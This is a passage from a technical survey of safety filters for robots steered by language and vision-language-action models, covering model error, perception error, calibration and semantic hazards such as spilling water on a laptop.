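Designers also simplify the model on purpose. A full model of an arm includes the mass of every link and the forces between them, while a model of its positions needs only velocities. The filter can therefore command joint velocities and leave the forces to the manufacturer's controller. *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* (2020) examines this approach on a six-joint industrial arm and finds that the safety of the real motion depends on the choice of α.

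*Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation* (2022) shows that the guarantee carries over to the full dynamics if the error between commanded and actual velocity shrinks exponentially, at a rate λ greater than the factor in α. Suppose the arm near the vase starts 0.5 m/s faster than the filter intended, with λ = 12 per second and the rule v ≤ 2h. Integrating the barrier condition with this shrinking error shows that the arm stays outside the margin if h is at least 0.5/(12 − 2) = 0.05 m at the start, which gives the motors room to catch up. The error has to keep shrinking even while the filter changes the command, so a motor that always trails slightly behind a changing command does not meet the condition.

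Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, prove a more general result. They divide a system into a slow part, which the safety rule concerns, and a fast part, such as motor currents. Designers build the filter as if the fast part settled instantly. The guarantee also holds for the whole system if the fast part is quick enough and starts close to where it would settle, and if the filter enforces h′ ≥ −α(h) + η with a positive margin η. The quicker the fast part, the larger the set the theorem certifies. In the vase example, the rule becomes v ≤ 2h − η, so the arm stops η/2 short of the old margin. Di Gregorio and colleagues demonstrate the method only in simulation, on a two-joint arm with motor dynamics and on a six-joint industrial arm.

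### Reachable sets computed from data

Filters that check whole plans can account for a disturbance from the start. One plan in the previous section moved the arm for 0.8 s and stopped it 0.21 m from the vase. A drift of up to 0.05 m/s in either direction shifts the arm by at most 4 cm over that time, so the reachable set at the end of the plan extends from 0.17 to 0.25 m from the vase. The filter can still accept the plan, but it needs a model and a bound on the drift to compute the set.

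In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez and colleagues replace the explicit model with recordings of the robot's past motion. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o steers a wheeled robot. In each cycle, GPT-4o receives the robot's position, heading, laser range readings and distance to the goal, and returns a short list of forward and turning speeds. The filter then calculates where each step could take the robot.

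Each recording contains a state, a command and the state that followed. For every planned step, the filter fits a linear model to the recordings around the planned command and uses it to predict the next set of possible states. It then enlarges that set to allow for the misfit between the linear model and the recordings, for random noise, and for what the robot might do in situations between the recorded ones. The last allowance extends Lδ/2 in each direction, where δ is the greatest distance from any possible combination of state and command to the nearest recorded one. L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply the robot's response can change as the state or command changes.

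If any of the resulting sets touches an obstacle, the filter adjusts the commands step by step to move the sets clear of it. If it finds no safe plan within one time step, the robot carries out the previous one. The theorem states that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe if every plan goes through this procedure, whatever GPT-4o proposes. The proof is the induction over planning cycles from the previous section, combined with a result that the enlarged sets contain every state the robot can reach. It assumes that:

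- the obstacles do not move, and the robot senses all of them instantly;
- the noise stays within a known bound;
- the robot's response is smooth, and L is at least as large as its true Lipschitz constant;
- the recordings are dense enough for the assumed δ, and the bounds obtained from them still hold when the robot is in use;
- the robot can brake to a full stop within a fixed number of steps and stay there indefinitely.

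The method no longer needs a correct explicit dynamics model, but it needs other assumptions about the same motion: a noise bound, a Lipschitz constant, good coverage, and behaviour that doesn't change after the recording. These assumptions are weaker in that they fit many different robots, but they are hard to check. For example, the team estimates the Lipschitz constant from the recordings, and the estimate can be too low if the sharpest change lies between the recorded points.

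The recordings consisted of 600 time steps in an empty environment. The method assumes that a robot's position does not affect how it moves, so the data mainly have to cover its heading and its two speeds. Spread evenly over combinations of these three quantities, 600 steps would provide about eight values of each. The recordings would not cover conditions that were absent when they were made, such as a wet floor or a heavy load.

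In the main experiments, a simulated TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot, drove among cubic obstacles and through a furnished house. Hafez and colleagues report no collisions in tests with three or five obstacles and plans of three, five or ten steps, but they do not say how many runs each combination had. The calculation took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds. A simpler filter that looked only one step ahead had to keep the robot 0.5 m from obstacles, compared with 0.1 m for theirs, and it failed to prevent some collisions. They also tested a real JetRacer, a small car, in a laboratory where ten motion-capture cameras tracked its position and heading. It drove around several boxes to its goal.

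These results show that the filter can run alongside a language model and keep the robot from hitting known obstacles. They are weak evidence that old recordings still describe the robot, because the floor, the load and the motors stay the same in a simulator unless someone changes them, and they change little during a short laboratory drive.

### Margins, adaptation and their price

Control theorists have a good reply to all this: a filter that allows for model error in advance can restore the original guarantee. For the drifting arm it is enough to change the rule to

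v ≤ 2h − 0.05

The condition h′ ≥ −2h now holds for any drift up to 0.05 m/s, and the arm keeps its full ten-centimetre margin. If the drift is actually 0.08 m/s, the arm crosses the margin by at most 1.5 cm, so slightly underestimating the drift has a limited effect.

Allowing for drift reduces the space in which the arm can work. When there is no drift, the arm stops 12.5 cm from the vase and can't pick up anything closer. If the designers are unsure and allow for 0.2 m/s of drift, it stops at 20 cm. They also have to justify the bound they choose. Alan and colleagues considered a theoretical bound on the lorry's disturbance difficult to derive, so they took the largest error they had measured and rounded it up. This is sensible, but the bound comes from one lorry without a trailer in a particular braking manoeuvre, and no theorem extends it to a loaded lorry on a wet road.

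A filter designed for the worst case can be too cautious to complete its task. In a simulation in *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026), a quadrotor had to fly through five gates in changing wind, with an unknown load that added 30% to its mass. The worst-case filter was safe from all 26 starting positions but never reached the goal, because it flew the quadrotor out of the test area within 0.35 seconds. Excess caution can also be dangerous. The team blames two crashes in tests with a small racing car on a fixed model that made the controller too conservative, so that the car strayed far from the track.

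The alternative is to adapt the filter as the robot moves. The filter that AL-Sunni and colleagues propose keeps a large bank of candidate models and compares their latest predictions with what the robot did. It then enforces the barrier condition for the model that fits best, or for every model that fits almost as well. In the simulation it was safe and reached the goal from all 26 starts, while three other adaptive filters did so from between 62% and 88% of starts. When those filters' optimisation problem had no solution near an obstacle, the software passed on the unfiltered command, and collisions followed.

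The hardware results also favour adaptation. A fan blew a small quadrotor towards an obstacle as it flew past. The filter let the quadrotor cross h = 0 in six of eight flights with a fixed model, but in none of eight with adaptation, which was the only difference between the two setups. The adaptive filter also kept the quadrotor safe while it carried a swinging load and after the team cut the load loose in mid-air.

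Its theorem still requires the bank to contain a model at least as pessimistic about h as the real dynamics, the filter to retain that model after each comparison, and the optimisation problem to have a solution. A wide enough tolerance guarantees that the filter retains the model, but nobody knows during a flight how wide it must be, so the team chose the tolerance by experiment. Wider tolerances kept the simulated quadrotor further from obstacles. Its median closest approach was 26.7 cm with the widest tolerance and 16.7 cm with the best-fitting model alone.

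In the real flights, the filter used only the best-fitting model, which was not necessarily pessimistic, so the flights support the method more than they confirm its theorem. Filters that estimate the dynamics continuously have a related problem, and *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) accounts for the error that remains while the estimate is still converging. An arm that relied on a bank of models would need a model of the arm holding the full watering can before someone put the can in its gripper.

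## What remains of it if the robot misperceives the scene?

The filter knows the distance d to the vase only as an estimate, which perception software calculates from camera images and depth readings. Suppose the estimate can be up to 0.04 m too large. The filter then enforces v ≤ 2h with a value of h that is up to 0.04 too high, so the real arm only satisfies

h′ ≥ −2(h + 0.04)

The argument used for drift in the previous section then gives

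h ≥ −0.04 m

The arm may come within 6 cm of the vase instead of 10 cm. If the arm also drifts towards the vase at up to 0.05 m/s, the bound becomes h ≥ −0.065 m, which leaves 3.5 cm of clearance. A steeper rule would reduce the loss from drift but not the 4 cm lost to misperception, because the arm stops where the software places the margin, however sharply it slows down.

An error in shape is harder to bound. Suppose the vase holds a branch that reaches 12 cm out to one side, and the software discards the branch as noise. The measured distance is correct from every other side, but an arm that approaches from the branch's side and stops 10 cm from the vase has already hit the branch. The error depends on the direction of approach, so a test from the front would not reveal it.

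If the software misses the vase altogether, there is no d, no h and no constraint. The planner's 0.20 m/s command goes to the motors unchanged. Designers could widen the margin from 10 cm to 50 cm and the arm would still knock the vase over, because the filter has nothing to measure the margin from. A wrong label can have the same effect. If the software mistakes the vase for the mug that the robot should pick up, the filter has to let the gripper touch it.

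### AEGIS

AEGIS is a safety filter for VLAs that needs no retraining of the VLA. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe the whole chain from camera image to corrected motion:

1. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) receives the instruction and a picture of the scene. It names the single most critical obstacle, for example "red milk carton".
2. An object detector looks for that name in the image, and AEGIS keeps the match with the highest confidence.
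3. Depth readings from two viewpoints turn the matching part of the image into a cloud of points in space. To remove stray readings, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the cloud's centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.
5. A control barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart. Its h is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. As long as h is positive, the plane separates the two. The filter also rotates the plane around the gripper as the arm moves, so that it does not block harmless motions.

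The last step takes about a third of a millisecond, and its safety proof is the Nagumo argument from earlier. The theorem states that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if steps 1 to 4 succeeded. That requires accurate safety assessment, precise filtering of the point cloud, and a complete representation of the obstacle, so that both ellipsoids enclose what they stand for. The theorem is still correct if the vision-language model names the milk carton and the arm hits a wine bottle, or if the discarded 20% of points included the neck of the bottle.

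To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves bowls, mugs and groceries. They took 16 tasks from the existing LIBERO benchmark and added an obstacle either close to the target object or in the arm's path. They ran each of the 32 resulting scenarios with 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The VLA was π0.5, which has no collision avoidance of its own. When the arm could only translate the gripper, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9%. When the arm could also rotate the gripper, the share rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and the task success rate rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. The filter helped the robot finish its tasks because π0.5 often knocked over an obstacle that then got in its way.

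That is a large improvement, but collisions still occur in almost a third of the full-motion episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these mainly to perception: the system picked the wrong obstacle, located it inaccurately or trimmed its point cloud too much. They add that AEGIS constrains only the gripper, so other links of the arm may hit things. They don't report how many collisions each cause produced.

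The AEGIS results suggest that collisions depend on more than perception. AEGIS perceived the scene in the same way in both settings, yet the collision-free rate was nine percentage points lower with full motion. On the longest tasks, it fell from 79.6% to 59.8%.

### Later results on the same benchmark

The most direct way to test this explanation is to give a filter perfect information and count the remaining collisions. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, did this with a filter derived from AEGIS. (Agarwal also reran AEGIS itself and found 69.3% of episodes free of collisions, close to the original figure.) The version of the derived filter that guards only the gripper had collisions in 31.3% of episodes with camera-based perception and 21.9% with the obstacle's exact position and shape, so perfect perception removed less than a third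 of the collisions.

Guarding more of the arm also reduced collisions. Agarwal's full design, which puts five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm, lowered them to 25.2% with cameras and 14.4% with exact geometry. The remaining collisions have several possible causes. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid, the filter only approximates how the links move, and it holds each command until the next update. If the optimisation problem has no solution, the software carries out the VLA's original command. Agarwal lists these departures from the theorem and treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

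*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that guards the whole arm and whatever it is holding. The filter divides the workspace into small cells and marks the occupied ones, rather than fitting a shape to a named obstacle. It then solves Poisson's equation (a standard equation from physics) to obtain h, a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between them. In simulation, 91.2% of episodes were free of collisions, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS under the same rules, even though the team gave AEGIS the correct name of each obstacle.

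Most of the difference came from including the held object in the protected body. When Wilkinson and colleagues left it out, the rate fell to 76.7%. A robot that carries a carton past a bottle can hit the bottle with the carton, and an ellipsoid around the gripper doesn't cover the carton. So the largest gap in AEGIS's protection on these tasks may be the held object rather than perception or the arm's links, although the two filters differ in too many ways to be sure.

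English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct the VLA's next ten actions while the VLA is still generating them. Even with exact obstacle positions from the simulator, their method avoided collisions in only 82.8% of episodes. They compare this with 77.9% for AEGIS, but the comparison favours their method because AEGIS had to find the obstacles itself. In one scenario, their method's rate fell to 46%, against 78% for AEGIS, and they suspect that their ellipsoid model allows too little clearance for some shapes.

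AEGIS protects one object, so it must identify the right one. KNOWS, the filter in *Your Model Already Knows*, instead treats every object it detects as an obstacle except the one the robot is about to touch. It finds that object by reading one of the VLA's attention heads, a small part of the network that weights regions of the image. If no object stands out clearly, KNOWS treats every detected object as an obstacle. Averaged over the static scenarios, 73% of episodes were free of collisions.

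| Filter | Information about obstacles | Protected parts | Episodes without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, translation only | Cameras | Gripper | 77.9% |
| AEGIS, full motion | Cameras | Gripper | 68.9% |
| AEGIS, rerun with correct names | Correct name, position from cameras | Gripper | 73.0% |
| KNOWS | Cameras | Gripper | 73% |
| Constrained flow matching | Exact positions | Gripper | 82.8% |
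| Multi-link filter | Cameras | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 74.8% |
| Multi-link filter | Exact geometry | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 85.6% |
| VLPSA | Noiseless simulated sensors | Whole arm and held object | 91.2% |

These rates are only roughly comparable, because the teams counted collisions differently. Agarwal used the criterion from AEGIS's code, which flags an episode when the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, whatever moved it. In Agarwal's tests with moving obstacles, the robot had touched the obstacle in only 48% of the flagged episodes that used the filter. Wilkinson and colleagues excluded cases where the simulator reported contact between objects that were visibly apart.

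Fewer collisions do not always mean more completed tasks. Under Wilkinson and colleagues' rules, the robot completed its task in 55.5% of episodes with their filter and 68.1% with AEGIS. The share of episodes in which it completed the task without a collision was about the same, at 52.1% with their filter and 54.4% with AEGIS.

### Small errors, moving objects and wrong names

Agarwal also measured the effect of misplacing an obstacle by deliberately shifting the ellipsoid away from the real object. A shift of 25 mm preserved 92% of the filter's reduction in collisions, and 50 mm preserved 73%. The camera-based fit was typically off by 21 mm. These results are consistent with the vase calculation, in which each centimetre of error reduces clearance by at most a centimetre.

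Moving objects are a harder case. When the obstacle moved 50 mm from where the filter had first located it, the filter kept only 28% of its benefit. A filter that locates obstacles only at the start therefore goes out of date quickly. *Your Model Already Knows* added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that knew the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. That filter had collisions in 71% of episodes on average, hardly better than the 76% with no filter. KNOWS, which updates the positions in every control step, had collisions in 27%.

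Agarwal's filter follows a moving obstacle by tracking points on it from one camera image to the next. It updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second, during which the obstacles in the tests moved about 12 mm. A hand moving at one metre per second would cover 25 cm in that time. In the tests, tracking and wider coverage together reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%. A small physical arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

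Detecting an obstacle more often can increase collisions. When Agarwal's software repeatedly detected a stationary obstacle and refitted its ellipsoid, the collision rate rose by almost nine percentage points because the fitted shape changed from one image to the next.

Wrong names are rare in these tests, and an average collision rate can hide their effect. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave Agarwal's filter the same plausible but incorrect phrase, and the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was 22.44% both with these names and with corrected ones. Yet if the model always misnamed an owner's vase, the filter would not protect it.

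Wilkinson and colleagues' filter avoids the naming problem for obstacles, because it treats every occupied cell as an obstacle, whatever is in it. But the robot still has to touch some objects, so in the hardware tests a detector drew boxes around the object to pick up and the place to put it, and the software deleted everything in those boxes from the map. A wrong box can therefore delete an obstacle. Their guarantee is conditional on perception never underestimating the obstacles, and they note that even noiseless sensors cannot protect against an obstacle the sensors never observe.

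KNOWS has a subtler weakness because it uses the VLA's attention to choose which object to leave unguarded. *Your Model Already Knows* reports 80 long episodes in which the team recorded this attention without using it for the filter. Early attention to the target predicted success well. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one had the higher attention score 89% of the time. The signal is therefore least reliable when the VLA is about to fail. Because KNOWS takes its perception from the planner, it loses some of the independence that lets other filters leave the planner out of the proof.

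### Building the error into the barrier condition

If designers have a bound on the error, they can subtract it in the rule, as they can with drift. Let ĥ be the value of h that the filter calculates from its estimate. For an error of up to 0.04 m, the rule becomes

v ≤ 2(ĥ − 0.04)

The arm then keeps its full 10 cm margin, because ĥ − 0.04 is never larger than the true h. It stops 14 cm from the vase if the estimate is correct, and 18 cm away if the estimate is 4 cm too small.

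*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) extends this idea to systems in which a learned model converts measurements into a state estimate. Suppose the true state lies within a distance e of the estimate. The filter then needs a command that satisfies the barrier condition in every state within that distance. It can't check them all, but if the terms in the condition change only gradually from state to state, it is enough to enforce a stricter condition at the estimate:

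h′ ≥ −α(h) + e(A + B‖u‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the size of the command. The constant A limits how sharply the terms without the command can change, and B limits how sharply the command's effect can change. For the vase, A is 2 and B is zero, which gives the rule above. B matters for a jointed arm because the same joint speeds move the hand in different directions depending on the arm's posture, so an error in the measured posture does more harm when the command is fast. The term with ‖u‖ means the filter has to solve a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic program, but the problem is still convex, and standard software can solve it reliably.

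The guarantee now depends on e. The 2020 paper derives a worst-case error from how densely the training data cover the possible states, much as Hafez and colleagues did for a robot's motion. The derivation works if a measurement determines the state, and the paper leaves other cases to future work. Those cases are common in a kitchen. If a cereal box hides the vase from the camera, the image is the same whether or not the vase is there, and no value of e describes the difference.

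### Calibrating the error on past cases

Nobody can prove a useful worst-case error for a neural network that looks at arbitrary rooms. *Conformal prediction* replaces the proof with measurements. The designers collect N past cases in which they know the truth and give each one a score U for how wrong the software was, such as the number of centimetres by which it overestimated a distance. They also choose a tolerated failure rate r. They then sort the scores and take

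q = the k-th smallest score, where k = (N + 1)(1 − r), rounded up

If the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every order of the N + 1 cases was equally likely, its score is at most q with probability at least 1 − r. This is because the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1, so it is among the k lowest with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − r.

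With 99 past cases and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest overestimate was 4 cm, the designers add 4 cm to the margin, and the next overestimate will be within 4 cm with a probability of at least 90%. To guarantee 99%, they have to use the largest of the 99 overestimates. With only 98 cases and the same 99% target, k would still be 99, but there would be no 99th overestimate, so the method would return an infinite margin.

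The method requires no knowledge of how the network works and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but its guarantee is weaker than a worst-case bound. The 90% is an average over the possible calibration sets and the cases that might come up afterwards. If one vase in ten is glass and the software always misjudges glass, the guarantee can still hold even though the filter fails for every glass vase.

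The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, but designers usually have only one. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, about one calibration set in a hundred gives a true coverage of 82% or less, and every later errand uses that same set. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, correct for this by calibrating to a stricter target, chosen so that the coverage they want holds for 99% of possible calibration sets.

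### A calibrated detector on a walking robot

Dixit and colleagues wanted a four-legged robot to walk through unfamiliar rooms without hitting chairs. A pre-trained network drew a box around each chair it detected. The boxes were often wrong, so the team enlarged each one by an amount q on every side.

To find q, they simulated 400 rooms of 8 by 8 metres with one to five chairs in each. They ran the network from 2,000 positions in each room and scored the room by the smallest enlargement that would have covered every visible chair from every position. For a failure rate of 15%, q was 0.75 m. Boxes enlarged by that much would cover a narrow gap between two chairs, so the robot combines its views and treats a spot as occupied only if the enlarged boxes cover it in every view so far. This works because the calibration covers all the positions in a room together. If the boxes are right from every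 position, a spot that any view shows to be free is free.

The planner then stays within the free area and never enters a state from which a collision would be unavoidable. By the theorem, the robot avoids collisions in at least 85% of new rooms if the rooms come from the same distribution as the 400, the obstacles stand still, and the robot knows its own position.

In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions. Dixit and colleagues compared this with the more usual calibration, which averages the errors over positions instead of taking the worst one. That method gave an enlargement of only 5 cm, and with it the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in 54% of the rooms and hit something in 14%.

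They also tested a real robot in 30 room layouts, using the calibration from the simulator. It was safe in 90% of the trials, while the robot with the averaging method collided in half of them. This is encouraging, though a robot with a true safety rate of 80% would do at least this well in 30 trials about one time in eight. The real rooms contained four to eight chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms, and the chairs were models not used in training or calibration. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore did not apply to these trials, and their good outcome is evidence that the method tolerates some mismatch.

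How much calibration hinders the robot depends on how many rooms the team sets aside for it. Dixit and colleagues tried using some of the 400 rooms to improve the network before calibrating with the rest. With 200 rooms for each, q fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. When only 100 were left for calibration, q rose to 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76%.

### When the next case is unlike the past ones

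Exchangeability is hard to maintain when a robot follows language, because the person giving the instructions chooses the next case. Suppose the designers calibrate the distance error while the robot fetches mugs from an open table. Then someone asks it to take a sponge from the cupboard under the sink, where the light is worse, pipes hide half the objects, and the bottles are transparent. This errand is not a random draw from the errands in the calibration set, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies to it. The designers could include cupboards in a new calibration set, but the main appeal of such robots is that people can ask for things nobody listed in advance.

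The filter itself can break the premise even if the instructions stay the same. Suppose the designers record the perception software's errors while the robot moves without a filter, and use them to set the filter's margin. With the filter switched on, the arm takes a detour around the vase and its wrist camera views the vase from above. The recorded errors came from other viewpoints, so they may not be a good guide to the errors from this one. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS can push the arm to heights that are rare in the VLA's training data, where the VLA behaves erratically. Perception software may have the same problem.

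Dixit and colleagues call this *closed-loop distribution shift*. In their comparison, the averaging method exceeded its permitted rate of misdetections at every setting they tried. When they changed only the planner's preference for heading towards the goal, its misdetections rose from 54% to 64%. With worst-case calibration, the same change raised them from 0% to 2%, within the permitted 15%.

Worst-case calibration solves the problem for a robot that walks around furniture, because the robot's choices change only its viewpoint. An arm also changes the scene when it moves a cereal box, opens a cupboard or puts a mug in front of a vase. To cover every view the arm might get, the designers would have to calibrate over every arrangement of objects it could create as well as every position it could take.

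### From one object to a whole table

Suppose the calibration works and the error for each object stays within its bound with a probability of 99%. On a table with ten objects, if the errors are independent, the chance that all ten bounds hold is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Over seven such tables, the chance that at least one bound fails is about 50%. A failed bound may not cause a collision, since the arm may never go near that object, but the theorem no longer applies to that task.

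All ten bounds are more likely to hold on a table if the errors tend to occur together. If poor light spoils all ten estimates at once, the chance that every bound holds can be as high as 99%. However the errors are related, that chance is at least 90%, because each bound fails 1% of the time and the chance that at least one fails is therefore at most 10%.

Adding failure rates in the same way gives no useful limit on the risk over a whole movement. At 20 commands a second, a 15-second movement uses 300 estimates, and 300 failure rates of 1% add up to 300%. The real risk is probably far lower because successive images of the same vase are so similar, but a guarantee about single images doesn't establish that. Dixit and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring whole rooms instead of single images.

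## Which harms can a filter that knows only geometry not see?

Suppose the arm moves exactly as its model predicts and the perception software measures every distance correctly. The arm carries a full mug across a desk, 0.30 m above a laptop. The filter keeps the mug at least 0.10 m from everything else, so h = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 m. The arm moves sideways at 0.6 m/s, which leaves the height and therefore h unchanged. Then the planner commands a stop, and the arm brakes at 2 m/s².

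While a mug slows down at a steady rate a, the water rises at the front by ra/g, where r is the mug's radius and g is 9.8 m/s². For a radius of 4 cm and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the rise is about 8 mm, and sloshing adds to it. If the water started 5 mm below the rim, some of it spills and lands on the laptop about a quarter of a second later.

Throughout, h stays at 0.20 m. The theorem is still correct, and seven of its eight premises hold. The fourth is false because the constraint set allows a full mug above a laptop, which people do not want.

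### Same state, same verdict

A filter computes its output from the state x and the proposed command p. Suppose x omits something that affects the harm, such as the contents of a mug. If x and p are the same for a full mug and an empty one, the filter returns the same command for both. If it passes p, the full mug spills, but if it blocks p, it also stops the robot from moving the empty mug, even though moving it would do no harm.

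This argument applies however the filter works, whether it uses a control barrier function, a neural network or an exact solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi game. A wider margin doesn't help, since with a margin of 0.25 m instead of 0.10 m, h would still be positive (0.05 m). Giving the filter a memory of past states doesn't help either, because the two scenes can have the same history of x.

The filter's one other option is to change p into a command that is harmless in both scenes. If it always limited acceleration to 0.5 m/s², the water would rise by only 2 mm. But the limit would also slow an empty mug, which would need at least 2.8 s instead of 1.4 s to move one metre from standstill to standstill.

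More generally, let C_z be the set of acceptable states when the missing variable has the value z. A filter that doesn't know z can rule out harm only by keeping the robot in states that belong to C_z for every possible z. With mugs, that leaves the robot slow but useful. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example, a robot that serves peanuts to someone with an allergy. Almost any food is dangerous to somebody, so a filter that had to protect every possible guest without knowing their allergies could hardly let the robot serve anything.

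*LEASH* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for robots run by large pre-trained models, states that explicit constraints address only the hazards that someone can specify in advance as constraints on the state. That leaves out hazards nobody has thought of and hazards the state cannot express. For example, someone may trip over a low drawer that a robot leaves open in a hallway. The drawer's position can be part of x, so engineers could write a rule about it, even if nobody has thought of one. With the mug, no rule about x could separate the harmful scene from the harmless one.

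### A filter with and without semantic rules

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, measured how often a robot with a geometric filter breaks semantic rules. A person steered a seven-joint arm over a table by remote control. The team compared no filter, a filter with only geometric rules, and a filter that also had semantic rules, such as keeping a cup of water out of the space above a laptop. They tested each method on 40 trajectories, five for each of eight pairs of a scene and a held object.

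Each method's score was the share of time steps in which the robot broke at least one rule. The same rules applied to all three methods and covered semantic hazards, collisions with the surroundings, collisions of the arm with itself, and joint limits. The geometry-only filter's score therefore includes any violations of the semantic rules, which it did not enforce.

| Objects in the scene | Held object | No filter | Geometry-only filter |
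|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36.3% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28.1% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% |

In five pairs, the geometry-only filter allowed violations in 31% to 65% of time steps. In the other three it allowed none, presumably because no semantic rule restricted where the arm could go. The filter with semantic rules allowed no violations in any pair.

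These percentages measure time spent breaking a rule, not harm. A robot can hold a cup above a book for two thirds of a run without spilling anything. The semantic rules came from a language model, and the third filter enforced the same rules that the team used for scoring. Its score of 0% therefore shows that an ordinary barrier function can enforce such rules once it has them, but not that the rules are right.

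Over the books, the geometry-only filter left no violations with a dry sponge but left violations in 65% of time steps with a cup of water. This contrast is close to the one in the argument about x and z, though a cup and a sponge also differ in shape. The results also vary widely, with only five trajectories per pair. In the five pairs with violations, the geometry-only filter's standard deviations range from 9 to 33 percentage points, so the difference between 50.3% and 49.9% for the candle near the balloons is not meaningful.

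### Adding the missing variable

The obvious remedy is to add z to the state. The theorem then works as before, with an h that depends on both x and z. For the mug, let ℓ be the distance from the water to the rim. If we ignore sloshing, the mug does not spill as long as ra/g is at most ℓ, so the filter can enforce

a ≤ gℓ/r

The filter now treats a full mug and a half-empty one differently. With 5 mm to spare, the limit is 1.2 m/s². With 2 cm to spare, it is 4.9 m/s², which is more than this arm's brakes can deliver, so the rule has no effect.

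But the new rule can conflict with the old ones. At 1 m/s, an arm that may brake at only 1.2 m/s² needs 0.41 m to stop instead of 0.25 m. If someone reaches into its path 0.35 m ahead, the arm has to spill the water or hit the hand, so the designers must decide beforehand which rule takes priority. They also need a model of how z changes. Sloshing alone would add at least the height and speed of a wave to the state, and how the liquid sloshes depends on its properties and the shape of the mug.

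The robot also has to measure ℓ. A camera at table height cannot see into an opaque mug. A force sensor in the wrist can weigh the mug, but a heavy mug may be full or may just have thick walls.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, show how much estimation such variables require. They call ordinary filters "semantically blind" and extend one to account for four kinds of risk: kinetic energy, potential energy, severity of contact, and heat. Their mobile robot matches camera images with laser range readings to pick out each object. A neural network trained on catalogue product weights then estimates the object's mass from its picture and dimensions. The software calculates kinetic energy from this mass and the relative speed, divides it by a reference energy, and caps the result at one. It also scores how close the object's predicted path over the next five seconds comes to the robot's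 route. Higher risk scores change the field that steers the robot away from obstacles. The demonstration took place in a simulated restaurant, so it doesn't show how accurate these estimates would be in a real one.

Zheng and colleagues treat the mass as a rough estimate and add a margin. This is sensible because two closed cardboard boxes of the same size and print look the same to the network, even if one is empty and the other is full of books. The argument about x and z therefore applies to sensors as well. If two scenes produce the same readings, the software calculates the same z for both, and the filter returns the same command. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot with no sense of smell can't detect spoiled milk before serving it. Adding a freshness variable to the state would not change that, because none of the robot's measurements could supply its value.

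### What it would take to express a hazard

Sinha and colleagues place hazards on a spectrum from physical to semantic, based on how much the judgement depends on context and how much time passes between breaking the rule and the harm. An elbow hitting a vase is close to the physical end because the vase breaks immediately, in any household. A blanket on a space heater is closer to the semantic end. They see no clear boundary between physical and semantic hazards, because semantic mistakes have physical consequences. They also consider it infeasible to list all semantic constraints, and extremely hard to define a state space that captures both the physical and the semantic side of a scene.

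The two axes do not always go together. In another of their examples, a robot turns off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. This hazard depends almost entirely on context, yet it could hurt someone on a dark staircase within seconds. An open drawer is a geometric hazard, but someone may trip over it hours later. For a filter's designers, it is more useful to sort hazards by what they would have to add to the filter to handle each one.

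To prevent some hazards, a geometric filter needs only a label on a region of space. To keep water away from the space above a laptop, Brunke and colleagues copy the laptop's measured points upwards past the arm's reach and fit a smooth shape around the column. The barrier function is negative inside that shape. The state still consists of joint angles, and the usual proof applies if the labels are correct. In a real kitchen, the same method stopped an arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

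However, a column directly above the laptop can be too narrow. Water that leaves the mug at 0.6 m/s and falls 0.30 m travels about 15 cm forwards, so it can still land on the laptop if the mug brakes just short of it. Brunke and colleagues' filter can reduce this problem by also making the arm approach the column more slowly. The filter discourages tilting only through a penalty in its optimisation problem, because a hard limit could leave the problem without a solution. The penalty reduced the median rotation speed by 75% for a cup of water, but the invariance theorem does not cover the penalty.

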